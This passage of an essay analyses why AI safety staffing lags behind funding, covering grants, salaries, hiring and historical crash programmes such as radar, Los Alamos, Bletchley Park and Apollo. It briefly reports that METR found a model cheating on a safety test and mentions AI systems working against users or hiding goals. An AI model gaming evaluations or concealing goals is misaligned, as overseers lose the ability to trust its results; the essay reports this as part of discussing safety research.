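This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a funder may pay out a commitment over several years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Hiring also lags behind funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that this research nonprofit raised the money during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. McAleese's September 2025 count was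 too early to include most of those recruits.

Some of the money also pays for things other than extra staff. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. Computing can cost almost as much as people. Anthropic budgets $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, which is nearly as much as the stipend. A nonprofit that budgeted the same amount for each of ten existing researchers would spend $1.8 million a year without hiring anyone.

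### METR's trouble hiring

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that the organisation was short of talent, not money. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger and that METR could raise the money for this. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about models' internal reasoning.

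METR's finances support Barnes's claim. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million from a group of donors (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Since the interview, it has reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, enough to pay all 35 employees the top advertised salary for four years.

In an undated appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR has since raised more money and increased its salaries, but it still wants more people than it can find.

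METR can hire some people, however. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits donors and strong interest from candidates for a series of hires, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes, former contractors and an experienced chief operating officer. METR is short of people partly because it wants to be many times larger, an aim that would leave any organisation short at an ordinary rate of hiring. Its hiring standards also contribute. If METR lowered them, it could fill posts sooner, but its senior staff would have more supervising to do.

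### Salaries and shares

Nonprofit salaries have caught up with those at AI companies. An old METR advert, from when it had about 12 technical staff, offered $158,000 to $276,000. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert offered $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for exceptional researchers, and the top of the range for evaluation execution is higher still. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies.

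The companies' own job adverts support this. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* originally offered $315,000 to $340,000, and the March 2026 version offered $350,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) offered $250,000 to $445,000.

| Post | Date of advert | Base salary | Company shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, research engineer or scientist | undated, older | $158,000 to $276,000 | no |
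| METR, evaluation execution | 2026 | $286,000 to $503,000 | no |
| Anthropic, alignment | undated, older | $315,000 to $340,000 | yes |
| Anthropic, alignment | March 2026 | $350,000 to $500,000 | yes |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | May 2026 | $250,000 to $445,000 | yes |

The top of METR's pay range rose by 82 per cent between the two adverts, although the jobs are not identical. The top of Anthropic's rose by 47 per cent. Shares now account for most of the gap between company and nonprofit pay. If a company adds shares worth $400,000 a year to a $400,000 salary, a nonprofit has to pay $800,000 a year in cash to match it. Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks more company staff might join nonprofits despite the lower pay if regulation gave outside evaluators an established role.

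Shares can also make it easier to leave, because employees who can sell them can afford to take a job that comes without any. Anthropic recently had what Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster stock market launch. Some researchers do not choose the highest offer. According to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026), Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the risks from AI were so high.

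### When extra money mostly raises pay

The number of extra people employers can hire with a larger budget depends on the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent pay rise brings in 2 per cent more workers. If it is close to zero, as it might be for a job that takes ten years to learn, employers who offer more money mainly bid against one another for the same people.

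Suppose an entire budget goes on pay and the elasticity, *e*, stays constant. The budget equals staff × pay, and staff rises in proportion to pay^*e*, so the budget rises in proportion to pay^(1 + *e*). If donors multiply the budget by *g*,

*pay rises by a factor of g^(1/(1 + e)), and staff by a factor of g^(e/(1 + e)).*

Take a field of 100 researchers who each earn $300,000, and double its $30 million budget.

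| Elasticity | Researchers afterwards | Average pay | Share of the new money that goes to the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $600,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 126 | $476,000 | 59% |
| 1 | 141 | $424,000 | 41% |
| 2 | 159 | $378,000 | 26% |

Even with an elasticity of 2, doubling the money raises the number of researchers by only 59 per cent.

The economist Austan Goolsbee looked for this effect among American scientists and engineers in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. Using survey data on pay, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50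 per cent too high. Wages also rose at firms that got no federal money, so they could afford less research.

A large grant to one safety organisation could similarly raise what universities and small nonprofits have to pay. But philanthropy is probably not the main reason AI safety salaries are rising. METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, and those companies would have bid up pay even if donors had given nothing extra. Some of the new philanthropic money only lets nonprofits keep competing for staff.

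The supply of workers may also be more elastic in AI safety than in science as a whole, because the field is small and can draw on the much larger number of people who build AI systems, some of whom could move without years of training. An individual employer can grow faster still by recruiting from other safety organisations. METR's technical staff roughly doubled, from about 12 to 25, as its advertised pay rose by about 80%, but this is weak evidence about the supply of people to the whole field because some of METR's recruits already worked on safety.

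Higher pay explains only part of why money has grown faster than staff. If all funding had increased sixfold, as Coefficient Giving's did, and had all gone on salaries while staff grew by half, average pay would have quadrupled in two years. METR's advertised pay has less than doubled since its technical team was half its present size. The rest of the gap must come mainly from computing, multi-year commitments and hiring that has not happened yet.

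In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000), Paul Romer argued that the American government had encouraged firms to do more research without checking whether universities would train more people to do it. He proposed rewarding universities that produced more science and engineering graduates, and offering graduate students fellowships they could take to the university of their choice.

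Funders of AI safety already pay for many fellowships, but permanent jobs with enough supervision seem scarcer, so Romer's argument doesn't support funding more fellowships alone. A grant would add to the supply of independent researchers if it paid a senior researcher to supervise three junior employees for two years, but not if it only helped one nonprofit outbid another.

### Moving people or adding them

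Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to a new organisation, Resolution, which will do mathematical and experimental research on alignment and try to automate part of that research. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at AISI, leads it. Its founders come from AISI and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks develop during training. They were already working on AI safety, so founding Resolution did not in itself add people to the field.

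The grant is worth up to $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models and small to medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer.

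Holding back nearly a third of the grant is sensible when nobody knows how quickly Resolution can find good staff. However, Resolution could meet a hiring target entirely by recruiting from other safety organisations. Suppose it hires 50 people, 30 from such organisations and 20 from elsewhere. The field gains 20 people if nobody replaces the 30, and 35 if their old employers fill 15 of the vacancies with people from outside the field. A funder that wants a larger workforce should therefore ask where recruits came from and whether their former employers replaced them.

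METR has also hired people away from other organisations. Engels came from Google DeepMind's safety team, and Joe Benton announced in September 2026 that he had left Anthropic's to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. If so, he may do more good as an outside evaluator than he did inside a company. A transfer can be worthwhile even though it doesn't increase the total number of safety staff, particularly when the old employer can easily replace the person who left.

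Founding an organisation can also add people indirectly. Irving may attract theorists who would never have applied to a government institute, and researchers who already know one another can start work with less supervision. But AISI and Timaeus lose some of their most experienced people, who would otherwise have trained newcomers.

### Too few people to give the money away

Funders are short of staff themselves. Splitting Coefficient Giving's $1 billion evenly among the estimated 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide would leave each with $17 million to $33 million to distribute a year, and they also handle other donors' money. Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time.

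In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At $500,000 per person, $30 million would pay for 60 people for a year, but the money goes unspent if nobody has time to assess their projects. Yet Coefficient Giving had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied, and it often hired fewer grantmakers in a round than it had planned.

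Because it could not hire fast enough, Coefficient Giving has tried to get more done with the staff it has. It shortened investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It also makes larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One large grant takes less work than dozens of small ones, but large grants favour organisations that can already manage a large budget. Faster decisions also leave less time to find out whether an organisation can use the money well.

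One critic doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the community for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to organisations that look good and are short of money. The critic could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. If short-term staff can make these decisions well, Coefficient Giving could use them too.

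A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that such funds mostly respond to applications, which is the quicker part of grantmaking. Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for work that nobody is doing, designs a project and persuades someone to lead it, which takes much more time and knowledge of the field. The grantmaker added that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants a wider range of donors, or because Coefficient Giving funded it recently and has not had time to reassess it.

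Temporary staff can't do the whole job, for the reasons given in the reply, but they could still handle routine renewals. Recent graduates can do some of the work too. Several of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers joined soon after university and granted large sums within 18 months. But Coefficient Giving can hire only so many recent graduates before it needs more managers, and research organisations face the same limit.

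Some funders spread the work of choosing grants across more people. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Manifund, a platform on which individual "regrantors" choose projects independently and money can arrive within days. Resolution will also use a small part of its grant to fund other people's research. These arrangements draw on the judgement of people who know the research well, but assessing proposals leaves researchers less time for their own research or supervision.

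The shortage could get worse. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and newly wealthy Anthropic shareholders may soon bring an enormous amount of money into the field. METR may not be able to take much of it directly, because 金融界 reports that it refuses donations even from employees of frontier companies. Other nonprofits could take the money, but someone would still have to help the new donors choose among them.

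### Looking for founders

Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is trying to find founders for the organisations that grantmakers think are missing. The project combines a public call for founders with direct outreach, pitch days and workshops. Talent scouts will look for candidates, and anyone who refers a successful founder can earn a bounty. The organisers want entrepreneurs who care more about solving a large problem than making large profits. Like Barnes, they consider talented people scarcer than money.

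Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. If those founders come from the companies' safety teams, Tailwind will at first move people within the field. A founder who has been making models more capable would add to the safety workforce, as would an executive from another industry who has already built a company. The executive might also bring the management experience that safety organisations lack.

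Catalyze Impact has also helped people set up AI safety organisations, including 11 in one group. Luthien, for example, is turning research on AI control into tools that companies can use, while Anchor Research tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. These founders can work on problems that larger organisations have neglected. But each new organisation needs someone to handle its finances, contracts and hiring, and the field already has many very small organisations.

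New founders therefore add most to the field's capacity if they bring colleagues or can recruit from outside the field. Otherwise they will compete with METR and Resolution for the same researchers. A funder could sometimes get more from the same money by giving a proven research leader a team inside an existing organisation, which already has operations staff and managers.

### Giving money before people arrive

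Coefficient Giving does not think the gap between money and staff is a reason to slow down. It argues that organisations need time to plan, hire and expand, so money they receive now is worth more than the same amount in two years. It is also preparing for a possible wave of donations, which a larger field could use better. It still expects to reject many good proposals.

Early money is particularly useful for hiring people who need training. An employer with one year of funding has good reason to prefer someone who can contribute immediately. An employer with three years can hire a junior researcher, accept slow progress at first and benefit from the training later. It can also recruit managers and operations staff before the researchers who will need them. Epoch AI, which has a three-year grant, is roughly tripling its capacity.

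An organisation of 10 people that grows by 40 per cent a year from the start of 2027 will have about 20 by the start of 2029. If it can't get the money until 2029, it would have to double in a single year to reach that size by 2030, with its 10 existing staff supervising 10 newcomers. If AI matches the best human experts by 2030, as Patel expects, money that arrives in 2029 may come too late to train anyone. If Erdil's later date is right, funders have more time to find out which organisations spend their money well.

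## How did wartime and space programmes find experts quickly?

Governments have sometimes built up technical staffs much faster than 20 to 25 per cent a year, the rate at which AI safety seems to be growing. Four well-documented cases are the MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar; Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb; Bletchley Park, where Britain broke enemy ciphers; and NASA during the Apollo programme of Moon landings.

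| Programme | Staff near the start | Staff near the peak | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | 30, December 1940 | 3,897, August 1945 | 8 months |
| Los Alamos | about 100 scientists planned, early 1943 | more than 1,800 technical soldiers, plus civilians, September 1945 | unclear |
| Bletchley Park | 130, 1939 | 8,955, January 1945 | 11 months |
| NASA and its contractors | about 75,000, June 1961 | about 420,000, January 1966 | 22 months |

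Small organisations double easily, so the first two doubling times look more impressive than they are. Even so, those times are far shorter than the three to four years technical AI safety takes to double. All four programmes got their senior people by reassigning experts from universities, companies and other parts of government. They then trained less experienced people for narrower jobs.

### Radar at MIT

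In September 1940, a British mission brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. It produced about a thousand times more microwave power than competing devices, which made it possible to build radar sets small enough for aircraft. American officials wanted one central laboratory to develop the technology and asked MIT to host it, although Karl Compton, MIT's president, had reservations.

Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist, did much of the recruiting. He knew the people who had built particle accelerators, and they already understood high-frequency electronics. Lee DuBridge left the cyclotron project at the University of Rochester to become director, Isidor Rabi came from Columbia, and two of Lawrence's own physicists joined. About 600 scientists were in Boston that October for a conference on nuclear physics, and some two dozen recruits signed secrecy agreements and then learned the laboratory's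 purpose over lunch.

At its first meeting, on 11 November, the group divided radar into seven components, such as antennas and receivers, and assigned an eighth section to fit them together. Nobody in the United States had built a microwave radar, but this division let a physicist make progress on one component without mastering the rest. The first set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941, when the laboratory had about 30 physicists. By late 1945 it had a staff of almost 3,900, according to the American Institute of Physics, so nearly everyone joined after a small team had shown that the idea worked.

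At the laboratory's peak, only 1,189 of its staff, about three in ten, were scientists or engineers. The others included technicians, draughtsmen, mechanics and secretaries. As the armed forces drafted the male technicians, the laboratory trained women to replace them, and by the end of the war about as many women did technical work as secretarial work. Industrial firms built most of the radar sets, and one of the suppliers had previously made car locks.

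Many of the laboratory's most useful scientists were young, because younger physicists knew microwave techniques that older ones had never learned. This suggests that the laboratory did not depend on long experience, though the young scientists had already trained in physics. They were hard to replace. When the Massachusetts draft authorities demanded 50 men from the laboratory in spring 1944, Compton protested to the War Department, and the head of the government's wartime research office helped the laboratory keep them.

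Universities bore much of the burden because they lost staff to the laboratory. By 1945 it had staff from 69 academic institutions, and one former member recalled that more than a fifth of America's physicists had at some time worked in just one of its buildings. The government reimbursed MIT for the full cost of the research, including a share of its overheads, but money could not replace the physicists because every other laboratory wanted them too. Most of the staff returned to academia when the wartime laboratory closed in December 1945, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later took on many of the same people.

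### Moving whole teams to Los Alamos

When J. Robert Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos in early 1943, most good physicists were already doing war work. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* reports that he couldn't tell candidates what the job was, where they would live or how long they would be away. He spent three months travelling the country to persuade them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Conant, who chaired the government's defence research committee, helped get some of them released from other projects.

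Oppenheimer often recruited whole research groups. Teams from Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue had already worked under him on related physics. The Wisconsin group brought two particle accelerators. A Princeton group first went to Harvard to learn to run its cyclotron, then took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. These teams could start work sooner because they had their own leaders and equipment and already knew one another.

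Each move took people or equipment from another institution. Harvard temporarily gave up its cyclotron, and the Radiation Laboratory, itself an urgent war project, lost Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher. These transfers did not increase the number of physicists doing war work. They made sense only if those physicists were needed more for the bomb than for radar, and the government could make that choice for both projects.

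In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave new arrivals at Los Alamos a short course on what physicists already knew about building a bomb, and the staff spent the second half of the month in conferences planning the research. Serber's estimates of how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need turned out to be roughly right, so the basic theory was in place before most of the staff arrived.

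According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the first estimate that the project would need 30 scientists was ill-considered, and the first plan for the laboratory already allowed for about 100. The hardest people to find were technicians and administrators, who also had war jobs and were less willing than the scientists to put up with isolation. AI safety organisations now have similar difficulty finding operations staff and research managers.

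The Army helped to fill the gap by creating the Special Engineer Detachment in May 1943, so that the wider bomb project could get back technical workers whom the Army had drafted, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. From October, the detachment also supplied Los Alamos with drafted scientists who had not joined earlier, according to *Scientists in uniform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that nearly 475 of the detachment's soldiers had arrived by the end of the year, most of them engineers. Many worked directly with the scientists, while others were mechanics, machinists or electronics technicians.

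The Y-12 National Security Complex says that more than 1,800 of these soldiers were at Los Alamos by September 1945, and that 42 per cent of the workforce was in uniform at the height of the war effort. If both figures describe the same month, the laboratory had about 4,300 staff. If the percentage is from earlier, when there were fewer soldiers, the total was probably smaller.

The wartime staff at Los Alamos had to learn the project, but most already knew a trade. Their youth is the best evidence that the laboratory did not rely on established experts. The scientists' average age was only 29, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, and only about 29 per cent of the detachment's soldiers had a degree. But a physicist of 29 could already have spent ten years in study and research. The Army chose the soldiers for their technical backgrounds, and they had the highest average score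 of any unit on its general classification test.

### Machine operators at Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park is the closest example of training people from nothing. The codebreaking agency based there had 130 staff in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). Its senior people included linguists, historians and classicists who had broken codes in the First World War. From at least 1929 it also hired mathematicians, because other countries were starting to use cipher machines. Recruitment depended heavily on personal contacts. For example, the physicist Patrick Blackett played an important part in recruiting the mathematician Max Newman, according to Churchill College, Cambridge's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022).

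Two of the mathematicians, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, designed the Bombe, an electromechanical device that helped break messages enciphered on Germany's Enigma machines. The Bombe led to most of the agency's later growth. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, calculates that each Bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, so 200 machines needed about 2,000 people. Most of the operators were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. The agency had 159 Wrens in March 1942 and 2,546 in the winter of 1944.

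Few of these women had experience of codebreaking. Recruiters chose them for their family background, education and abilities such as languages, according to BCS's *Recruitment and training*, and they did basic military training before they arrived. Smithsonian Magazine's *Women Were Key to WWII Code-Breaking at Bletchley Park* recounts that the men in charge at first assumed women could not operate the machines, but the Wrens proved them wrong. Women made up 75 per cent of the workforce by 1945, according to Newnham College's *Research uncovers secrets of Newnham women sent to codebreak at Bletchley Park*.

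Beginners could do so much of the work because the experts had turned part of codebreaking into a routine. An operator had to run a machine correctly but did not have to choose which cipher to attack or design a new attack. Smith describes managers using factory methods in the machine sections, while the codebreakers and translators kept some of the freedom of a university common room.

Some junior recruits rose to senior posts. Bill Bonsall, who had studied modern languages at Cambridge, joined in January 1940 and became head of the section that dealt with German fighter aircraft. He learned intelligence work on the job, but he already had the languages he needed. A codebreaking agency could train someone with his background in wartime, but it could not have taught a recruit to match Turing's mathematical ability.

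Growth was difficult. The agency had only six Bombes by late summer 1941, and its sections fought over them. It was also short of women for clerical and machine work, and four leading codebreakers bypassed their superiors and complained to the Prime Minister. The episode contributed to the removal of the agency's head in early 1942. The codebreakers evidently thought that more support staff would help them more than better management of the staff they had.

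Of the 8,955 people at Bletchley Park in January 1945, 5,599 came from the armed forces. Staff usually stayed on the payroll of the ministry that had lent them, so nobody can reconstruct the full cost. The forces and the Foreign Office were the main users of the intelligence, which gave them a good reason to lend people. A university that loses a researcher to an AI safety organisation gets much less in return.

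### Contractors for Apollo

NASA inherited its first engineers from an older aeronautics agency. It then took over staff from the Vanguard satellite project and, in July 1960, the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun. After President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, NASA had to recruit far more widely. Its crewed spaceflight staff alone grew from 794 in June 1961 to 3,345 two years later, according to American Spacecraft's *Personnel Growth*.

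Contractors did most of the hiring. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA's workforce grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, while its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 to 376,700 between 1960 and 1965. Not all of these people worked on Apollo, but about two thirds of the scientists and engineers worked on crewed spaceflight.

NASA's contractors employed about two scientists and engineers for each one at NASA in 1960, and more than five by 1966. NASA's engineers increasingly specified and checked work they would once have done themselves. The contractors drew their new technical staff mainly from other companies or from their own other plants. Each firm brought its own managers, personnel department and workshops, so NASA did not have to supervise hundreds of thousands of people directly. NASA also contracted out routine work such as data processing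 and maintenance.

NASA was short of people who had managed projects on this scale, so it borrowed military officers who had developed weapons. It had 77 officers on loan at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966. One of them, the Air Force general Samuel Phillips, ran the Apollo programme from 1964 to 1969. The loans usually lasted three years, but many officers then left the forces for industry, and the services came to expect to lose their best people.

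New graduates made up 22 per cent of the scientists and engineers whom NASA hired in 1961–62, and 21 per cent in 1963–64. About 70 per cent came from industry or other parts of government. By one estimate, the United States had 235,000 more scientists and engineers at the start of 1964 than three years earlier, and NASA's programmes absorbed the equivalent of nearly a quarter of the increase. Graduates whom NASA did not hire also made reassignment easier, because other employers could use them to replace the people they lost.

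### Does AI safety have the same advantages?

The advantage AI safety most clearly shares with the wartime and space programmes is a large pool of people to recruit from. NASA's programmes employed about 4.6 per cent of American scientists and engineers in 1964. The same share of the roughly 519,000 people who build AI systems in the United States would be about 24,000, many times the number now working in technical AI safety. Most of them could not lead a research project, but the same was true of most people who worked on radar or Apollo.

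State power mattered less for recruiting senior scientists than for recruiting technicians and junior scientists, whom the draft helped to find. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but they refused, and Bacher promised to resign if the laboratory became military. They came because they found the work interesting and important. The government also controlled where scarce workers went, and *General Personnel*, an official history, describes how this worked in the rest of the bomb project. NASA expanded without such controls, mainly by giving contracts to industry.

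A government could do the same for AI safety, but it would have to know what to buy. NASA could write a specification for a rocket engine and test the engine when it arrived. Nobody can yet specify a safe superintelligence, so large contracts would suit narrower work such as securing AI companies' computers or building software for evaluations.

The wartime programmes also had a common enemy. The people who now work on AI safety may be just as committed as Oppenheimer's staff, but they disagree about how soon the danger will come and which research would reduce it. The companies that employ many of them are also racing to build more powerful models. Without an agreed goal, a call to join the effort is less persuasive.

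The lack of a clear test of success is a more serious problem. The physicists at MIT knew their radar worked when it showed buildings across the river, and a codebreaker can tell a solved message from gibberish. A good result on a safety test is harder to interpret, because the model may have cheated, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, or may behave differently in real use. Work is hard to hand to beginners when only an expert can tell whether it has succeeded.

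Some safety work has a clear test. For example, an AI agent either breaks into one of AISI's simulated networks or does not, so engineers from other fields can build and run such tests without first settling what would make an advanced AI trustworthy. This kind of work could probably grow at closer to wartime speed, but research on whether a model has hidden goals could not grow that fast, at least until someone finds a reliable way to check the answer.

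The older programmes also had rivals for staff. The radar and atomic bomb projects competed for the same physicists, and at the Radiation Laboratory, recruits from industry earned so much more than academics that managers had to offer selective pay rises in 1942 to protect morale. NASA and its predecessor lost more than 250 middle-ranking and senior employees to industry between 1955 and early 1960, and Congress responded by letting NASA pay more for a limited number of posts. But the government paid for most of the competing work and could decide which project took priority, whereas nobody has that authority when a nonprofit and an AI company want the same researcher.

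The AI companies could do some of the reassigning themselves. If the four companies that Glass.ai studied moved 5 per cent of all their employees to safety, they would add about 550 people and more than double their full-time safety staff. The engineers among them would already know how the company trains its models and have access to its internal systems. The companies could skip much of the usual hiring process, and no outside organisation would have to outbid anyone. They would lose some of these employees' current work, just as universities lost their physicists. In wartime, though, the universities could see that others were making the same sacrifice, whereas an AI company that acted alone would risk falling behind its competitors.

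### Crash programmes that failed

Historians have written so much about these four programmes because they succeeded. If most failed programmes also reassigned experts, then reassignment does not explain success. Suppose that nine in ten crash programmes reassigned experts and that doing so made no difference to the outcome. Four successful programmes picked at random would still all have done it

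*0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of the time.*

The four cases therefore show that organisations can assemble thousands of people within a few years, but they are much weaker evidence that doing so will solve the problem. Several of the accounts also come from successor laboratories or from colleges honouring their former students, which have little reason to dwell on wasted effort.

Other projects of the same period were less successful. According to Smith, Germany spent as much as two billion Reichsmarks on von Braun's rockets but still lost the war. Smith also notes that American codebreakers struggled throughout these years to keep up with the technology of their time, even though the country had plenty of engineers. In the 1930s, the US Army tried to develop microwave radar at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey. Its transmitters were too weak to detect a ship beyond about 900 metres or a vehicle beyond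 76, and the Army had given up on microwaves by 1936.

The Radiation Laboratory succeeded with the same basic idea less than five years later because it had the magnetron, which two physicists at the University of Birmingham had invented in February 1940. Hiring thousands of people at Fort Monmouth in 1936 would have achieved little unless one of them had invented the magnetron. Bletchley Park was similarly lucky, because the British had largely given up on Germany's military Enigma before they learned in 1939 that Polish codebreakers had attacked it successfully with machines.

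If Tsimerman is right that nobody yet has the ideas needed to make a superintelligence safe, that part of AI safety is closer to Fort Monmouth than to the Radiation Laboratory. It still needs more people, because a larger and more varied group is more likely to find the missing idea. But they must be able to work on an open problem without close direction, and such people are the hardest to find quickly. Unlike DuBridge's laboratory, a field in this position could hire in advance the engineers and managers it would need to expand rapidly once someone finds the idea, but it would have to pay them for work that might never be needed.

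## What happened when training and research budgets were expanded quickly?

The wartime laboratories and Apollo got their senior staff mainly by reassigning people who were already experts. A field that grows for more than a few years also has to train new ones. The United States tried to train people quickly in its war factories, nuclear navy, physics departments and medical laboratories, and historians and economists have studied the results of some of these efforts.

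### Ten-hour courses for factory supervisors

By the time France fell in June 1940, American factories had more war orders than they could fill, and they stood to lose many workers to the armed forces if the United States entered the war. In August the government set up Training Within Industry (TWI), a free programme that taught supervisors how to get new workers producing quickly. TWI left the training of workers to the factories. Its policy was to deal only with what a plant's management could do to train its supervisors, according to the War Manpower Commission's *Training Within Industry Program*.

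One of TWI's first problems was a shortage of 350 lens grinders. TWI cut the grinders' training from sixty months to less than four, according to the manufacturing blog AllAboutLean. Employers at the time were handling other shortages by splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones, and TWI probably did the same to shorten the training this much. The new grinders almost certainly didn't learn everything the five-year training had covered.

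TWI then settled on three main courses. Job Instruction taught supervisors to break a job into steps and teach those steps to workers, Job Relations covered motivating workers and settling disputes, and Job Methods covered improving how people did a job. Each course took five two-hour meetings, in groups of at most ten. Instructors followed a manual, but the supervisors spent much of the time showing how they would apply the method to their own work.

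Most instructors were business people whose employers lent them to the programme. They attended a fifty-hour institute, where they took a course and then practised teaching it. TWI had planned for each instructor to learn all three courses, but to save time it taught each of them only one.

By the end of the war, TWI had issued about 1.75 million certificates. If every group had ten members, that took about 175,000 courses and 1.75 million hours of teaching, roughly a year's full-time work for 875 people. AllAboutLean's *Training within Industry* gives about 1 million certificates for Job Instruction, 490,000 for Job Relations and 244,000 for Job Methods, which add up to nearly the whole total. Fewer people than that were trained, because the total counts anyone who took all three courses three times.

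### Did the courses work?

*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) covers all 11,575 firms that applied to TWI. About 48 per cent got no training, and only 7 per cent got all three courses, largely because there were too few instructors. An instructor usually taught one course in one small area and then returned to an ordinary job, so a firm's chances of getting training depended a good deal on which instructors were available nearby. Trained and untrained applicants had similar trends in sales and productivity before the programme, so comparing them is fairly convincing.

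Within a year of training, sales were 5.3 per cent higher than at untrained firms. The difference peaked at 21.7 per cent after eight years and was 16 per cent after ten. Productivity was 6 per cent higher within a year and 27 per cent higher after ten years. Bianchi and Giorcelli also found that firms improved in the areas they had studied; those that took Job Relations, for example, had fewer strikes. Other economists reproduced the main findings in a comment on *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*.

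Most of this benefit came too late for the war. Only 8 per cent of the trained firms had received a course by the end of 1942, so the gain in wartime productivity was probably much closer to 6 per cent than to 27. Even a ten-hour course took more than two years to reach most of the firms that eventually received it. The applicants also had a lot of room to improve. Unsold stock and spare material made up more than 80 per cent of their current assets, a sign of poor production planning.

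TWI suited factories because a supervisor could divide a job into steps, demonstrate them, watch a newcomer repeat them and check whether the part came out right. Some safety work can be taught this way, such as connecting a new model to a standard set of tests, but choosing what to test can't be reduced to steps in a manual.

AI safety could more usefully copy TWI's decision to have its scarce instructors train supervisors, each of whom would train many other people. Ten hours may be enough to teach a researcher how to set a first project, notice when a newcomer is stuck and give useful feedback. If this let each mentor supervise a little faster or better, the field would gain capacity without finding more mentors.

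### A year of training for nuclear submarines

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982, interviewed officer candidates himself and rejected many whom the rest of the Navy would have accepted. Those he chose spent about six months in a classroom and about six more operating a prototype reactor on land. They then had to qualify again on their own ship's reactor. Rickover refused to lower the standard when ships were short of people.

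A year of training delays the first graduates, but the number who finish each year after that depends on how many suitable candidates, instructors and prototype reactors there are. The Navy also began training early. The crew of its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, trained on a prototype in Idaho before the submarine went to sea in January 1955. Between December 1959 and April 1967, the Navy commissioned 41 nuclear-powered missile submarines with two full crews each, so it had to staff 82 crews in under eight years, in addition to those of its other nuclear ships.

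The strict standards contributed to a shortage of nuclear-trained officers in the Navy for much of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1969 Congress approved a special bonus to persuade these officers to stay. Long periods at sea and well-paid civilian jobs also led officers to leave, so nobody can tell how much faster the fleet would have grown if the standards had been less strict.

The Navy measures the programme's safety by reactor accidents, and reports none in more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for a year). Such a record still leaves some uncertainty. If no accident happens in *n* reactor-years, the highest accident rate that is reasonably compatible with the record is about

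*3 ÷ n.*

For 7,000 reactor-years, that is one accident in about 2,300 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors could therefore have a true rate of one accident every 23 years and still, with some luck, have had none so far.

This measure also leaves out the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without the power to surface. The sinking does not count as a reactor accident because the reactor itself did not fail dangerously.

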